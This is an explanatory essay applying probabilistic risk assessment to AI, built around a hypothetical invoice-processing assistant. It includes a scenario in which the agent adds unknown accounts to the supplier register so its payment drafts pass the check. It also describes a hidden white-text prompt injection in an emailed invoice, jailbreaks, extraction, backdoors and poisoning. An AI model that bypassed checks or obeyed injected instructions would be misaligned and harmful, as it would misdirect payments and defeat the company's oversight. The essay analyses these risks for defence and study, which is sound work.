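# Operation beyond capabilities and adversarial attacks as sources of AI risk

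## What is a risk source, and what does a probabilistic risk assessment do with it?

Operation beyond capabilities and adversarial attacks are two sources of risk in the everyday use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Operation beyond capabilities means that people use a system, without intending harm, for tasks that its makers did not design it for and that nobody has shown it can do. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system behave against the interests or rules of those who run it. Engineers in older industries use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to list the ways harm could happen and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. This method suits operation beyond capabilities better, because analysts can often treat it as a rate, like the rate at which pumps fail. Attacks are harder to assess this way because attackers pick targets, try again and react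 to defences.

A hypothetical furniture wholesaler uses an AI assistant to read suppliers' invoices and draft payment orders. The assistant did well when the company tested it on typed invoices. Then a rushed bookkeeper uploads a stack of photographed, handwritten delivery slips. The assistant mixes up two suppliers and drafts a €30,000 payment to the old account of a firm that closed a year ago, and the payment goes out.

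In the second case, nobody at the company does anything unusual. An outsider emails an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI that reads it to replace the supplier's account number with another. The assistant drafts the payment with the substituted number, and the company pays €30,000 into that account.

Either way, the wholesaler is €30,000 short and a supplier is still unpaid. But the two cases need different remedies, so warning bookkeepers about handwriting would help only in the first.

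### Risk, harm, hazard and risk source

The terms need to be defined first, which risk analysts have found hard. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk" when the society was new. After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to explain their own usage.

Two definitions of risk now dominate, and the first comes from safety engineering. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write product standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of ...". The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*).

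The second definition comes from organisational management. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the international vocabulary ISO 31073, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be welcome or unwelcome. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, consider this definition less useful for advanced AI because it centres on the organisation that manages the risk, while the harm may fall on society. Even in the small example above, one victim is a supplier who never chose to use the assistant.

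The same vocabulary defines a risk source as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for general-purpose AI, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) take "risk" from the AI Act and "risk source" from ISO. They also widen "harm" to cover loss of value to people, so missing money counts. They point out that, under their definitions, risk sources lie causally upstream of harms. They add that other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same idea, and the ISO vocabulary includes a note that a hazard can be a risk source.

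In the wholesaler's first case, the risk source is the use of the assistant on handwriting, and in the second it is the outsider's attack. The harm is the lost money, and the events between source and harm are a wrong draft, a check that fails to stop it, and a transfer. The phrase "alone or in combination" matters because white text on an invoice is harmless unless it is combined with software that acts on whatever text it reads.

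People often confuse a source with a risk. Touzet and colleagues argue that much current practice in AI does this, because developers measure what a model can do and present the score as a finding about risk. They argue that a capability is at most a source, and that a score is an input to a risk model. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made the same distinction using the ocean, a hazard that carries great risk for someone crossing it in a rowboat and little for someone crossing it in a large liner.

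Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, argue that probability and severity alone do not describe AI risk in enough detail. They borrow a finer breakdown from disaster research: the hazard, the exposure (what could suffer harm) and the vulnerability (how susceptible it is). For the wholesaler, the exposure is the money that passes through the assistant, and the vulnerability is whatever makes a wrong draft hard to catch. They offer this scheme as an addition to the usual definition, and it overlaps with the ISO/IEC standards, which already count exposure and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm as parts of the probability. The breakdown gives a manager more ways to reduce the risk. The wholesaler cannot repair the model, but it can limit its exposure by capping the size of the payments.

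### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*.

A hazard, in their notation, is the same set with the probabilities missing.

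They objected to the popular formula "risk is probability times consequence" because multiplication can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score, while most people who have to live with the result do not regard them as equal. Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an average loss is not enough for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives more weight to the extremes.

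Answering the first question requires a baseline, because "wrong" means a departure from what was expected. Kaplan therefore advised analysts to begin by writing down the "as-planned" scenario, which describes how things go when nothing fails. The wholesaler's scenario might be that typed invoices come in, the assistant drafts payments to the right accounts, and the money arrives.

### An event tree and a fault tree

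An analyst can then use an event tree to trace how a departure can lead to harm. The tree starts from an initiating event, the first event in a chain that can end in harm, and follows it through each safeguard that may work or fail. Suppose the bookkeepers' use of handwritten slips leads to 20 drafts a year with a wrong account number. The company has software that checks each account against a register of known suppliers. An employee also looks at large payments, but not small ones. All the numbers here are invented.

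```
Draft with a wrong account (20 a year)
├─ register check stops it (0.9) ............ 18 a year, no loss
└─ register check misses it (0.1)
   ├─ small payment, nobody looks (0.5) ..... 1.0 a year, €800 each
   └─ large payment, employee looks (0.5)
      ├─ employee stops it (0.8) ............ 0.8 a year, no loss
      └─ employee misses it (0.2) ........... 0.2 a year, €30,000 each
```

The analyst multiplies the numbers along each branch. The bottom branch gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 large losses a year, or one every five years. The analyst then adds the results for branches that end in the same kind of outcome, so money goes astray 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 times a year. This addition is exact because no draft can follow two branches.

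The tree also shows why the triplets should stay separate. Five in six of the losses are small ones that nobody checked, so a manager who counts incidents would ask the employee to check small payments too. With the same miss rate of 0.2, that would save €640 a year, while halving the employee's miss rate on large payments would save €3,000. The total expected loss, €800 + €6,000 = €6,800 a year, doesn't show this difference. It is also unlike the loss in most actual years, because the wholesaler either suffers a large loss or does not. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a risk curve, which plots each level of damage against the chance of reaching or exceeding it. Here the curve has two steps, at 1.2 losses a year of €800 or more and 0.2 a year of €30,000.

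The multiplication is safe only if it follows the rule Paté-Cornell sets out, that the probability of two events together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*. The employee might miss only one error in twenty over all the drafts she sees. But the drafts that matter here have already passed the register check and reach her with a green tick beside them. If she trusts the tick and misses one error in five in these drafts, an analyst who uses her overall miss rate will put large losses at 0.05 a year, a quarter of the true figure.

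A fault tree can show where a figure such as the 0.1 for the register check comes from. It traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

```
Register check misses a wrong account (about 0.1)
└─ EITHER
   ├─ the wrong account is on the register (0.08)
   └─ BOTH (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02)
      ├─ the register is offline (0.05)
      └─ a clerk releases the payment anyway (0.4)
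```

An analyst multiplies the probabilities of causes that must occur together and adds the probabilities of alternative causes. The sum here, 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, is slightly too high because both alternatives can be true of the same payment. If they are independent, the overlap is 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016, which an analyst would normally ignore.

### Frequency, probability and lack of knowledge

The event tree uses both frequencies and probabilities. In the ISO vocabulary, a frequency is a number of events per unit of time, such as 20 wrong drafts a year, and a probability is a number from 0 to 1, such as 0.1 per wrong draft. "Likelihood" is a looser word that covers both. Converting a probability into a frequency requires the number of occasions per unit of time. For example, the 20 wrong drafts could come from 400 handwritten slips a year, with an error on one slip in twenty. A frequency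 can also be converted into a probability over a period. If losses arrive independently and at a steady rate *f* per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*f*), which is about 18% for the large losses, where *f* = 0.2.

Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" and "probability" differently. For them, a frequency is the result of any repeated trial, real or imagined, so the 20 a year and the 0.1 are both frequencies. They keep "probability" for a degree of belief, meaning how sure the analyst is. Paté-Cornell uses a die to explain the distinction behind these terms. The result of rolling a fair die is uncertain even though the odds are known. This is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the odds are unknown too, and this lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty.

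The wholesaler has both. Even if the true rate were exactly 1.2 losses a year, about three years in ten would have none. But the company does not know the true rate. Suppose its analyst gives a 25% chance that the assistant produces 5 wrong drafts a year, 50% that it produces 20, and 25% that it produces 80. The same tree then yields 0.3, 1.2 or 4.8 losses a year. Their average, weighted by the analyst's probabilities, is about 1.9. This is well above the middle estimate because the high estimate is much further from it than the low one.

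Evidence reduces this second kind of uncertainty through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising degrees of belief. The theorem multiplies each hypothesis's old weight by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the company finds four wrong drafts in three months, the weight on 20 a year rises to about 92%, the weight on 5 falls to about 8%, and the weight on 80 falls to almost zero. The chance variation from year to year does not change.

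For this reason Kaplan and Garrick reject the complaint that one cannot use probability when data are short. Probability, in their sense, is the tool for handling a shortage of data. They also hold that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same assessment, which is harder to accept for a new system. Another analyst might have started from 10, 40 and 160 wrong drafts a year, and the method allows it. Three months of records may not be enough to remove the difference between the two assessments, though years of records would be.

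### What the method assumes

PRA became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme and then spread to nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and other industries, according to Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. The best-known early example is the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts of nuclear plants started with initiating events such as a ruptured pipe, worked out the state of the plant after each sequence of events, and then estimated how much radioactive material would escape, where the weather would carry it and who lived there. The study's critics focused on the uncertainty in its risk curves. The second version of Kaplan and Garrick's definition included that uncertainty by using a family of curves to show degrees of confidence.

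The method worked for power plants partly because engineers can draw how a plant's pumps, valves and pipes connect, and because those parts have track records. Paté-Cornell notes that where a part was new, the designers of the first plants could turn to the reactors in US Navy submarines. It also helped that the causes of failure were not deliberate. An earthquake may strike every safeguard at once, a serious complication that analysts model explicitly, but its timing does not depend on whether the backup pump is in repair.

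Another objection to the Reactor Safety Study was that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding an "other" category for everything nobody has thought of. They argued that its probability can also be based on evidence, since by definition no such event has happened in all the years of operation so far. This reply is good when there are many such years. A common statistical rule of thumb is that *T* years without an event are compatible with a frequency of up to about 3/*T* a year. That upper limit is 0.003 a year after a thousand reactor-years without such an event, but 6 a year after six months with a new AI assistant.

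### Where AI systems strain the assumptions

Wisakanto and colleagues, who propose a version of PRA for AI that relies on broad bands of likelihood, begin with the difficulty of assessing an AI system part by part. An engineer can assess a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. A modern neural network cannot be divided up this way, and its decision procedure is opaque even to its makers. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to how developers produce such models. An optimisation procedure fits billions of numbers to data, so there is no blueprint from which anyone could derive the behaviour. They think tests do not fully make up for this, because a system's behaviour in a laboratory is unlikely to settle how it will behave among real users.

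This difficulty is real, but it doesn't affect the whole analysis. The event tree above treated the assistant as a single part with an error rate, and every line after the first was an ordinary safeguard that an analyst could study with the usual methods. The difficulty lies in estimating that error rate and in accounting for any link between the model and the safeguards. If the assistant also writes the summary that the employee reads before she approves a payment, one misreading can produce both a wrong draft and a summary that makes it look correct.

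A developer may retrain or replace a model several times a year. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. For the wholesaler, a new version means that the three months of records describe a product it no longer uses. Those records are still of some use, as records from a similar plant would be, but the assessor has to judge how much. An update also reaches every copy of the system at the same moment, so a fault tree should include it as a shared cause of failure, like an earthquake.

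The assumption that no one plans the harm is also false in the wholesaler's second case. An outsider who learns that the software checks only whether an account is on the register can pose as a new supplier, get an account registered, and then send the doctored invoice. The figure of 0.1 came from honest mistakes, so it does not apply to him. Risk analysts disagree about whether any figure could.

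Open-ended use makes the first step of the method, describing the as-planned scenario, harder. A pump has one job, so its as-planned scenario can be described in one line. People buy a general-purpose assistant because it will attempt almost anything they type, and Zanotti and colleagues observe that the risks of such systems are often hard to analyse in advance. Nobody had written down which documents the wholesaler's assistant was for, so the bookkeeper broke no rule when she uploaded the handwritten slips.

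## When is an AI system being operated beyond its capabilities?

The bookkeeper's upload went beyond what the wholesaler had tested. It is harder to say whether it went beyond anything else, because "beyond its capabilities" can refer to four boundaries. These are the purpose the provider states, the conditions the engineers designed the system for, the range of work in which tests have shown that it performs well enough (its validated range), and what it can actually do. A use can cross any one of these boundaries without crossing the other three.

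### Four boundaries

Suppose the firm that sells the assistant, its provider, had documented it more fully. The provider's instructions describe a tool for paying supplier invoices. Its engineers' working notes assume clean scans of printed documents in any European language. The provider and the wholesaler have tested the assistant on printed invoices in English, German and French, and it got 99% of them right.

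The stated purpose depends on what the provider has written and said. The AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, the sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. A salesman who promises that the assistant reads anything may therefore widen its purpose without any change to the software. The wholesaler could exceed only the stated purpose by using the assistant to read printed receipts for staff expenses. The engineers had such receipts in mind, the provider tested them with good results, and the assistant reads them well. The provider left them out of its instructions only because it did not want to handle employees' data.

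The design conditions are the engineers' assumptions about the setting. A bookkeeper who photographs printed invoices with her phone breaks the assumption that invoices will be clean scans. If the company had already tested the assistant on 500 such photographs and found the usual 1% of errors, she would still be within the stated purpose, the validated range and the assistant's ability. The design conditions can become part of the stated purpose, because the Act's definition of purpose includes the context and conditions of use. They remain a separate boundary only where the engineers' assumptions are left out of the documents that define that purpose.

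An invoice in Portuguese falls outside only the validated range. The instructions cover it, the engineers allowed for it, and the assistant happens to read it correctly, but nobody had checked whether the assistant could read Portuguese invoices.

For a system to be operated beyond its abilities but within the range its tests covered, the tests must have been too coarse to reveal an error. Suppose the wholesaler buys from a parent company and its subsidiary, whose names differ by one word, and the assistant confuses such pairs nearly every time. Their invoices are printed in English, the category on which the assistant scored 99%. But only three of the 600 invoices in the test set came from firms with near-identical names, so these errors barely affected the average.

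Tests can also understate ability. Evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unsolved questions about the most capable general-purpose systems. The validated range may therefore leave out things the system can do, as well as include things it cannot.

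The bookkeeper's case is simpler than most because handwritten delivery slips lie outside all four boundaries. In harder cases, the validated range is usually the most useful boundary for an analyst. She can check it before anything goes wrong, provided that someone kept the test records, whereas she can judge ability only from results. Outside the validated range, she also has no evidence that the measured error rate in her event tree still applies. The assistant may make no more errors in Portuguese than in English, but she has no grounds for entering 1%. Going outside only the stated purpose may change who is responsible for a loss, but it does not change the error rate.

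### Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one

The word "beyond" has two senses here. A task may be too hard for the system, so the system fails, as the assistant did on handwriting. Or the system may succeed at a task that nobody designed it for or tested it on.

Wisakanto and colleagues draw a similar line between two kinds of hazard. Incompetence-based hazards come from a system's limits and errors, when it seems to try to do something people want and fails. Competence-based hazards arise when a system succeeds at something people do not want. These categories do not exactly match the two senses of "beyond", because an untested success is a hazard only when its results are unwelcome. The Portuguese invoice, for example, was an untested success that harmed nobody.

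An AI system can also complete a task in an unwelcome way. Suppose the wholesaler has a backlog of unpaid invoices. The manager gives the assistant access to the register of known suppliers and instructs it to get the payments through. The register check rejects some of the drafts because the accounts on them are not in the register. The assistant adds each missing account and the drafts pass, so it has completed the task in a way that nobody had considered or tested.

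In the event tree, the register check used to stop nine wrong drafts in ten, and now it stops none. With 20 wrong drafts a year and the other figures unchanged, the company has 10 small losses and 2 large ones, so the expected loss rises from €6,800 to €68,000 a year. Misreading alone would cause the same loss only if the assistant got 200 of the year's 400 handwritten slips wrong, which somebody would probably notice.

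Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms, and much of their argument is about how hard these hazards are to foresee. Measures such as accuracy and robustness capture many failures at known tasks, because the tester knows what a right answer looks like. To find competence-based hazards, the tester has to consider a broad range of possible behaviour, including ways of reaching a goal that nobody specified in advance. The researchers add that a highly capable system can create more risk by doing something harmful exceptionally well than by failing at its expected task.

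They give little evidence for this ranking. A hazard that is hard to foresee is more likely to meet no safeguard, as in the register example, but it is not necessarily large. They cite a large evaluation in which models gave harmful advice on request and also made ordinary errors, which shows that both kinds of hazard occur but not which does more damage. Incompetence can be a serious hazard. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) cites research on speech-to-text tools that transcribe medical consultations. The resulting health records contained racial commentary, violent language and medical treatments that the software had made up.

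Wisakanto and colleagues are more convincing when they warn about mixtures of the two. A system may plan well but understand side effects poorly, so that it carries out an unsafe plan competently. For example, the assistant that edited the register was able to change the entries but took no account of what the register was meant to prevent.

### Related terms from engineering and law

Other fields have terms that overlap with operation beyond capabilities but describe different things, so an assessor who treats the terms as interchangeable may investigate the wrong problem.

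| Term | What it describes | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Mainly the surroundings | A written limit to clean scans of printed documents |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Mainly the user | A rushed bookkeeper uploads handwritten slips |
| Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) | The system | The assistant confuses firms with similar names |
| Distribution shift | The surroundings | Several suppliers adopt a new invoice layout |
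| Overreliance | The user | An employee approves a draft because of its green tick |

The operational design domain, a term from automated driving, is a written description of the conditions in which engineers designed a system to operate properly. Of the four boundaries, this one corresponds to the design conditions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of a driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city roads or in a storm. A written domain doesn't show that anyone has tested the system throughout it.

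Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse is judged against the stated purpose, so using the assistant on the Portuguese invoice is not misuse, even though nobody had tested it on one. Using it on staff receipts is misuse under this definition if the provider could have foreseen it, even though the assistant reads them well. The definition also includes no test of intent, whereas operation beyond capabilities excludes use by people who mean harm.

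ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. It calls their cause a "functional insufficiency", which may be a gap in the specification or a limit in performance. For example, a working camera may be unable to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The insufficiency leads to danger only under a triggering condition, in this case the position of the sun.

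Khlaaf considers hardware techniques, including fault trees, unsuitable for AI systems. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic. Each has a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design or another relevant factor. This is a good reason not to treat a model's failures as random wear. But the idea of a triggering condition helps to answer the objection, because an analyst can still count how often the condition occurs. If the assistant confuses the same two firms every time, the analyst can measure how often invoices from those firms arrive.

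Distribution shift occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from the data its developers trained or tested it on. It can take a system outside its validated range even when users have not changed how they use it. If several suppliers change their invoice layout, for example, a rule about handwriting will not help, and the company needs a way to detect the change.

Overreliance means trusting an output more than its accuracy warrants. It can happen even when a system is operated within all four boundaries, and it affects a different part of the event tree. Uploading handwriting leads to more wrong drafts, while trusting the green tick leads the employee to miss a larger share of them. Overreliance and operation beyond capabilities often occur together, because a person who trusts a system too much is also more likely to give it work it hasn't been tested on.

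Either a user or the organization that deploys an AI system can be responsible for its use beyond its capabilities. François and colleagues count users who operate a system outside its intended scope among the sources of unintentional harm. They have a separate category, "inappropriate deployments", for immature systems and for harm that results from misunderstandings about how a model behaves. If a doctor dictates as instructed into software that her clinic bought, the mistake may lie in the clinic's decision to buy it. This distinction changes what a risk assessment should count, because a bookkeeper's lapse affects one set of documents, while a clinic's decision may put every later consultation outside the validated range.

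### The problem of general-purpose models

All these terms depend on somebody having decided what the system was for. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, explain a rash and read an invoice, and its developer may have intended only that it be useful. One objection is therefore that a model with no designed range cannot be operated beyond it.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that task-specific systems are built to perform a defined task, while general-purpose systems "lack a shared purpose". Their applications tend to share only technical properties, such as model size and computing use, which do not correspond to any particular use that might worry a regulator. *Mind The Gap* (2026) extends the objection to agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through repeated steps and the use of software tools. An agent generates its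 own route to the goal, so a purpose that the provider fixed in advance may describe little of what the agent does. For example, the assistant that edited the supplier register took a route it had generated itself while pursuing its stated goal of getting invoices paid.

Touzet and colleagues pointed out that such models have no blueprint. This also supports the objection, because even a developer who wanted to state the design conditions in full would have nothing to derive them from.

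The objection is strong against two of the four boundaries, the stated purpose and the design conditions, but the validated range and the model's ability still apply. Every model has a limited test record and fails at some tasks, so people can use it outside its validated range or beyond its ability whether or not anyone gave it a purpose. In practice, the validated range of a general-purpose model is a collection of separate test results, and a company may find it hard to tell whether any of them covers delivery slips from its own suppliers.

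### Setting a range for each deployment

Khlaaf proposes defining an operating range for each use of a model, rather than one for the model itself. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and have no single assessment for a "generic" vehicle that might fly, float or drive. An organisation that wants to use one model for several jobs would carry out a risk assessment for each.

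Khlaaf widens the operational design domain for this purpose to include, besides the application, the people involved, the routes by which data and instructions enter, the protected characteristics of the people the system affects, and the assets at stake. Assessors have to consider every category, even one that does not look like a source of risk. For the wholesaler, the result might be a page stating that the assistant drafts payments from printed invoices, that three bookkeepers upload them, that invoices also arrive by email, and that one employee approves large payments. From that page, the bookkeeper would have learned that handwritten invoices were outside the domain, and the manager would have seen that strangers can get text to the assistant by emailing an invoice.

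*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) contains a more formal version, the "operational envelope". It specifies, among other things, the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must hold in every run and the regulations its decisions must follow. This partly addresses the difficulty with agents, because limits on actions apply whichever route the agent takes. An envelope that didn't allow the agent to edit the register would have prevented the tenfold rise in losses. The proposal also includes a certificate that ties the test evidence to one version of the agent, so an update takes the system out of its certified range even if people keep using it in the same way.

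European regulators are moving towards a similar demand. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), draft European Commission guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk under the AI Act unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft therefore treats a system without stated limits as if it were also meant for high-risk uses.

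A stated operating range can still mislead if it is narrower than the system's actual use. Wisakanto and colleagues raise this problem in connection with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given application. An assessor who needs a manageable argument may choose too narrow a context and so exclude some of the risks. If the wholesaler writes "printed invoices only" and assesses only those, its assessment will look excellent but omit the loss that actually happened. The company has to enforce the limit, for example with software that rejects handwriting, or estimate how often people will ignore it.

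### Assessing all plausible uses

The other reply to the objection starts from what people are likely to do. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to identify plausible uses beyond the intended one, including those that customers might attempt without the developer's encouragement. It suggests brainstorming, reading industry publications and looking at how people use competing products. It also recommends involving marketing and sales staff, who are likely to know that small suppliers still write delivery slips by hand. The developer then assesses each plausible use and may forbid it or add controls. The paper recommends starting this work at the planning stage and repeating it at major milestones or at least once a year.

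Barrett and colleagues use the term "misuse case" for both accidents and malice because one measure can often deal with both. For example, software that accepts only inputs meeting set criteria may stop a careless upload as well as a hostile one. Grouping the two helps teams choose safeguards but is less helpful for estimating likelihood, because a careless bookkeeper will not study the criteria and look for a way around them, as an attacker might. Barrett and colleagues allow teams to treat accidents separately as long as they consider both, and a probabilistic assessment has good reason to do so.

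Khlaaf thinks it is unproductive to presume that assessors must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. Barrett and colleagues limit the assessment to plausible uses, but the list for a popular chatbot would still be very long. Wisakanto and colleagues accept a shallower assessment because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

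A probabilistic risk assessment can use both replies. A range for the deployment provides the as-planned scenario, which Kaplan told analysts to write down first, and a list of plausible uses provides the departures from it. Different firms can also do the two parts, since the wholesaler knows what its suppliers send and the provider can see what many customers try.

In practice, organisations usually have neither part in place. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks for anticipating misuse "remain immature", particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on context, prompting and the tools that others connect to them. Some developers publish documents that set out a model's intended uses and limitations, but the practice is uneven, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The safety frameworks of many leading AI companies concentrate on what a model can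 do and how it tends to behave, and address less systematically where and how people deploy it. Ziosi and colleagues class the neglect of unintended uses as a failure of implementation, their term for cases where experts appear to agree on what organisations should do.

They see a deeper problem in deciding where one system ends and another begins. The wholesaler's assistant might combine one firm's language model, another's document scanner and a third's payment software. There is no standard method for listing such dependencies or saying who is responsible for the connections. Each part may stay within its own validated range even though nobody has tested the three together.

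## What counts as an adversarial attack on a deployed AI system?

Connecting a model, a document scanner and payment software also gives strangers a way to attack the system. The invoice with the white text looked like the company's test invoices, but the accuracy measured on those does not apply to it, because nobody had designed them to mislead the assistant.

Intent makes the invoice an attack. If a supplier's software left a stray line of white text in a template and the assistant misdirected a payment as a result, that would be an accident, and an analyst could count how often such accidents happen.

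### Goal, knowledge, access and point of entry

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies only deliberate attacks and leaves out failures such as plain inaccuracy. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An assessor of a system already in use needs to know the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and point of entry. NIST groups the last two under "capabilities".

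The taxonomy lists four attacker goals. An integrity violation makes the system do what the attacker wants, such as send a payment to the attacker's account. An availability breakdown keeps other people from using the system. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information about people or the model itself. Misuse enablement, which NIST adds for systems that generate text or images, means bypassing the owner's restrictions on the system's use.

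A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and internal design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and uses the same interface as any customer. Many attackers fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. Secrecy gives a model limited protection, because an attacker can develop an attack on a model whose parameters are public and then use it on a closed one.

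Attackers can have different kinds of access to an AI system. Someone with query access can ask the model questions. Someone with resource control can change a document or web page that the model will read later. Someone with model control can alter the model's parameters, for instance because the developer has released them.

The sender of the doctored invoice wanted an integrity violation, and he needed to know only that software reads the wholesaler's invoices. He had resource control, and his point of entry was the company's inbox. His access matters a great deal when estimating the likelihood of an attack, because anyone can email the company, while only three bookkeepers can type into the assistant.

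### The attacks that happen during deployment

Spam filters were an early target of evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker benefits from the error, for example when a fraudulent message reaches its victim. Researchers have also caused errors in a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and in face recognition with printed spectacle frames. These attacks may work because models rely on patterns in the data that mean nothing to people, so a change that a person would ignore can alter the result.

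Real attackers often use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing an optimal change. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. An assessor who counts only technically skilled attackers would miss most of these people.

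A jailbreak is an attack by the system's own user, who wants output that the developer's rules forbid. Jailbreaks are possible because developers train models to refuse certain requests without removing the underlying ability. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and it can fail when an input is unlike anything in the safety training or when the model's training to follow instructions favors complying. Anyone who controls the model itself can train the refusals away without needing a cleverly worded prompt.

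In a prompt injection, the instructions come from a third party, and the user is often the victim. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, because it also uses "prompt injection" for some attacks by users.) The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The attacker gains the system's permissions. A chatbot that only summarises web pages might give a false summary, while an agent with access to email might forward private messages. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for such attacks on agents.

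In an extraction attack, the attacker gets information out of the system. Models memorise some of their training data, larger models more than smaller ones, and a suitable question can make them reproduce a phone number or an email address. Attackers may also want the developer's standing instructions, the documents a company has connected to the model, or the model itself. Sometimes an attacker only needs to learn that someone's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis.

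Attackers can copy a model by querying it and collecting its answers, because every answer reveals something about how it works. Each query may look ordinary and each answer may be correct, so a monitor that examines one exchange at a time could miss the attack. This counts as an attack because the answers together reveal what the owner meant to keep private. A good copy can also enable further attacks, since it gives the attacker some of the advantages of white-box knowledge.

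An attacker can overload a system because the amount of computing depends on the input, and a short request can trigger a lot of work. The attack slows the service or makes it unavailable, and may leave the owner with a large bill. A third party can do this too, by planting a brief instruction that makes the model do a long task before it answers the user.

### Poisoning, ordinary intrusion and misuse

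An attacker who poisons training data acts before deployment, but the harm may come long afterwards. The attacker might train in a backdoor, a hidden response that a chosen word can later trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later safety training. An event tree should therefore treat planting a backdoor and triggering it as separate events, and the company that uses the model may be able to observe only the second. The line between training attacks and deployment attacks is less clear when a system keeps learning in use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and they poisoned it within 24 hours. Planting a false document among those that a model looks up while answering is a deployment attack, because it involves no training.

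NIST treats break-ins to the servers that run AI as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes a borderline case. The security firm Codewall gained full access to the database behind Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's AI platform for its staff, through SQL injection. In this technique, known since the 1990s, a database runs text as a command when it should only store the text or look it up. The database also held the instructions that govern Lilli's answers, so an intruder could have rewritten them. An assessor can estimate how likely such a break-in is using records from ordinary software, but has to include altered AI answers among the consequences. Codewall sells this kind of test, and the security analyst Edward Kiledjian thinks its account overstates what it demonstrated.

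Attacking an AI system also differs from using one to do harm. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a polite email announcing a supplier's "new account number" is misusing it, but he has broken no safeguard if the chatbot writes such emails for everyone. A hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity has attacked it without harming anyone else. Attack and misuse overlap when someone has to defeat a safeguard to do harm.

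### The GTG-1002 campaign

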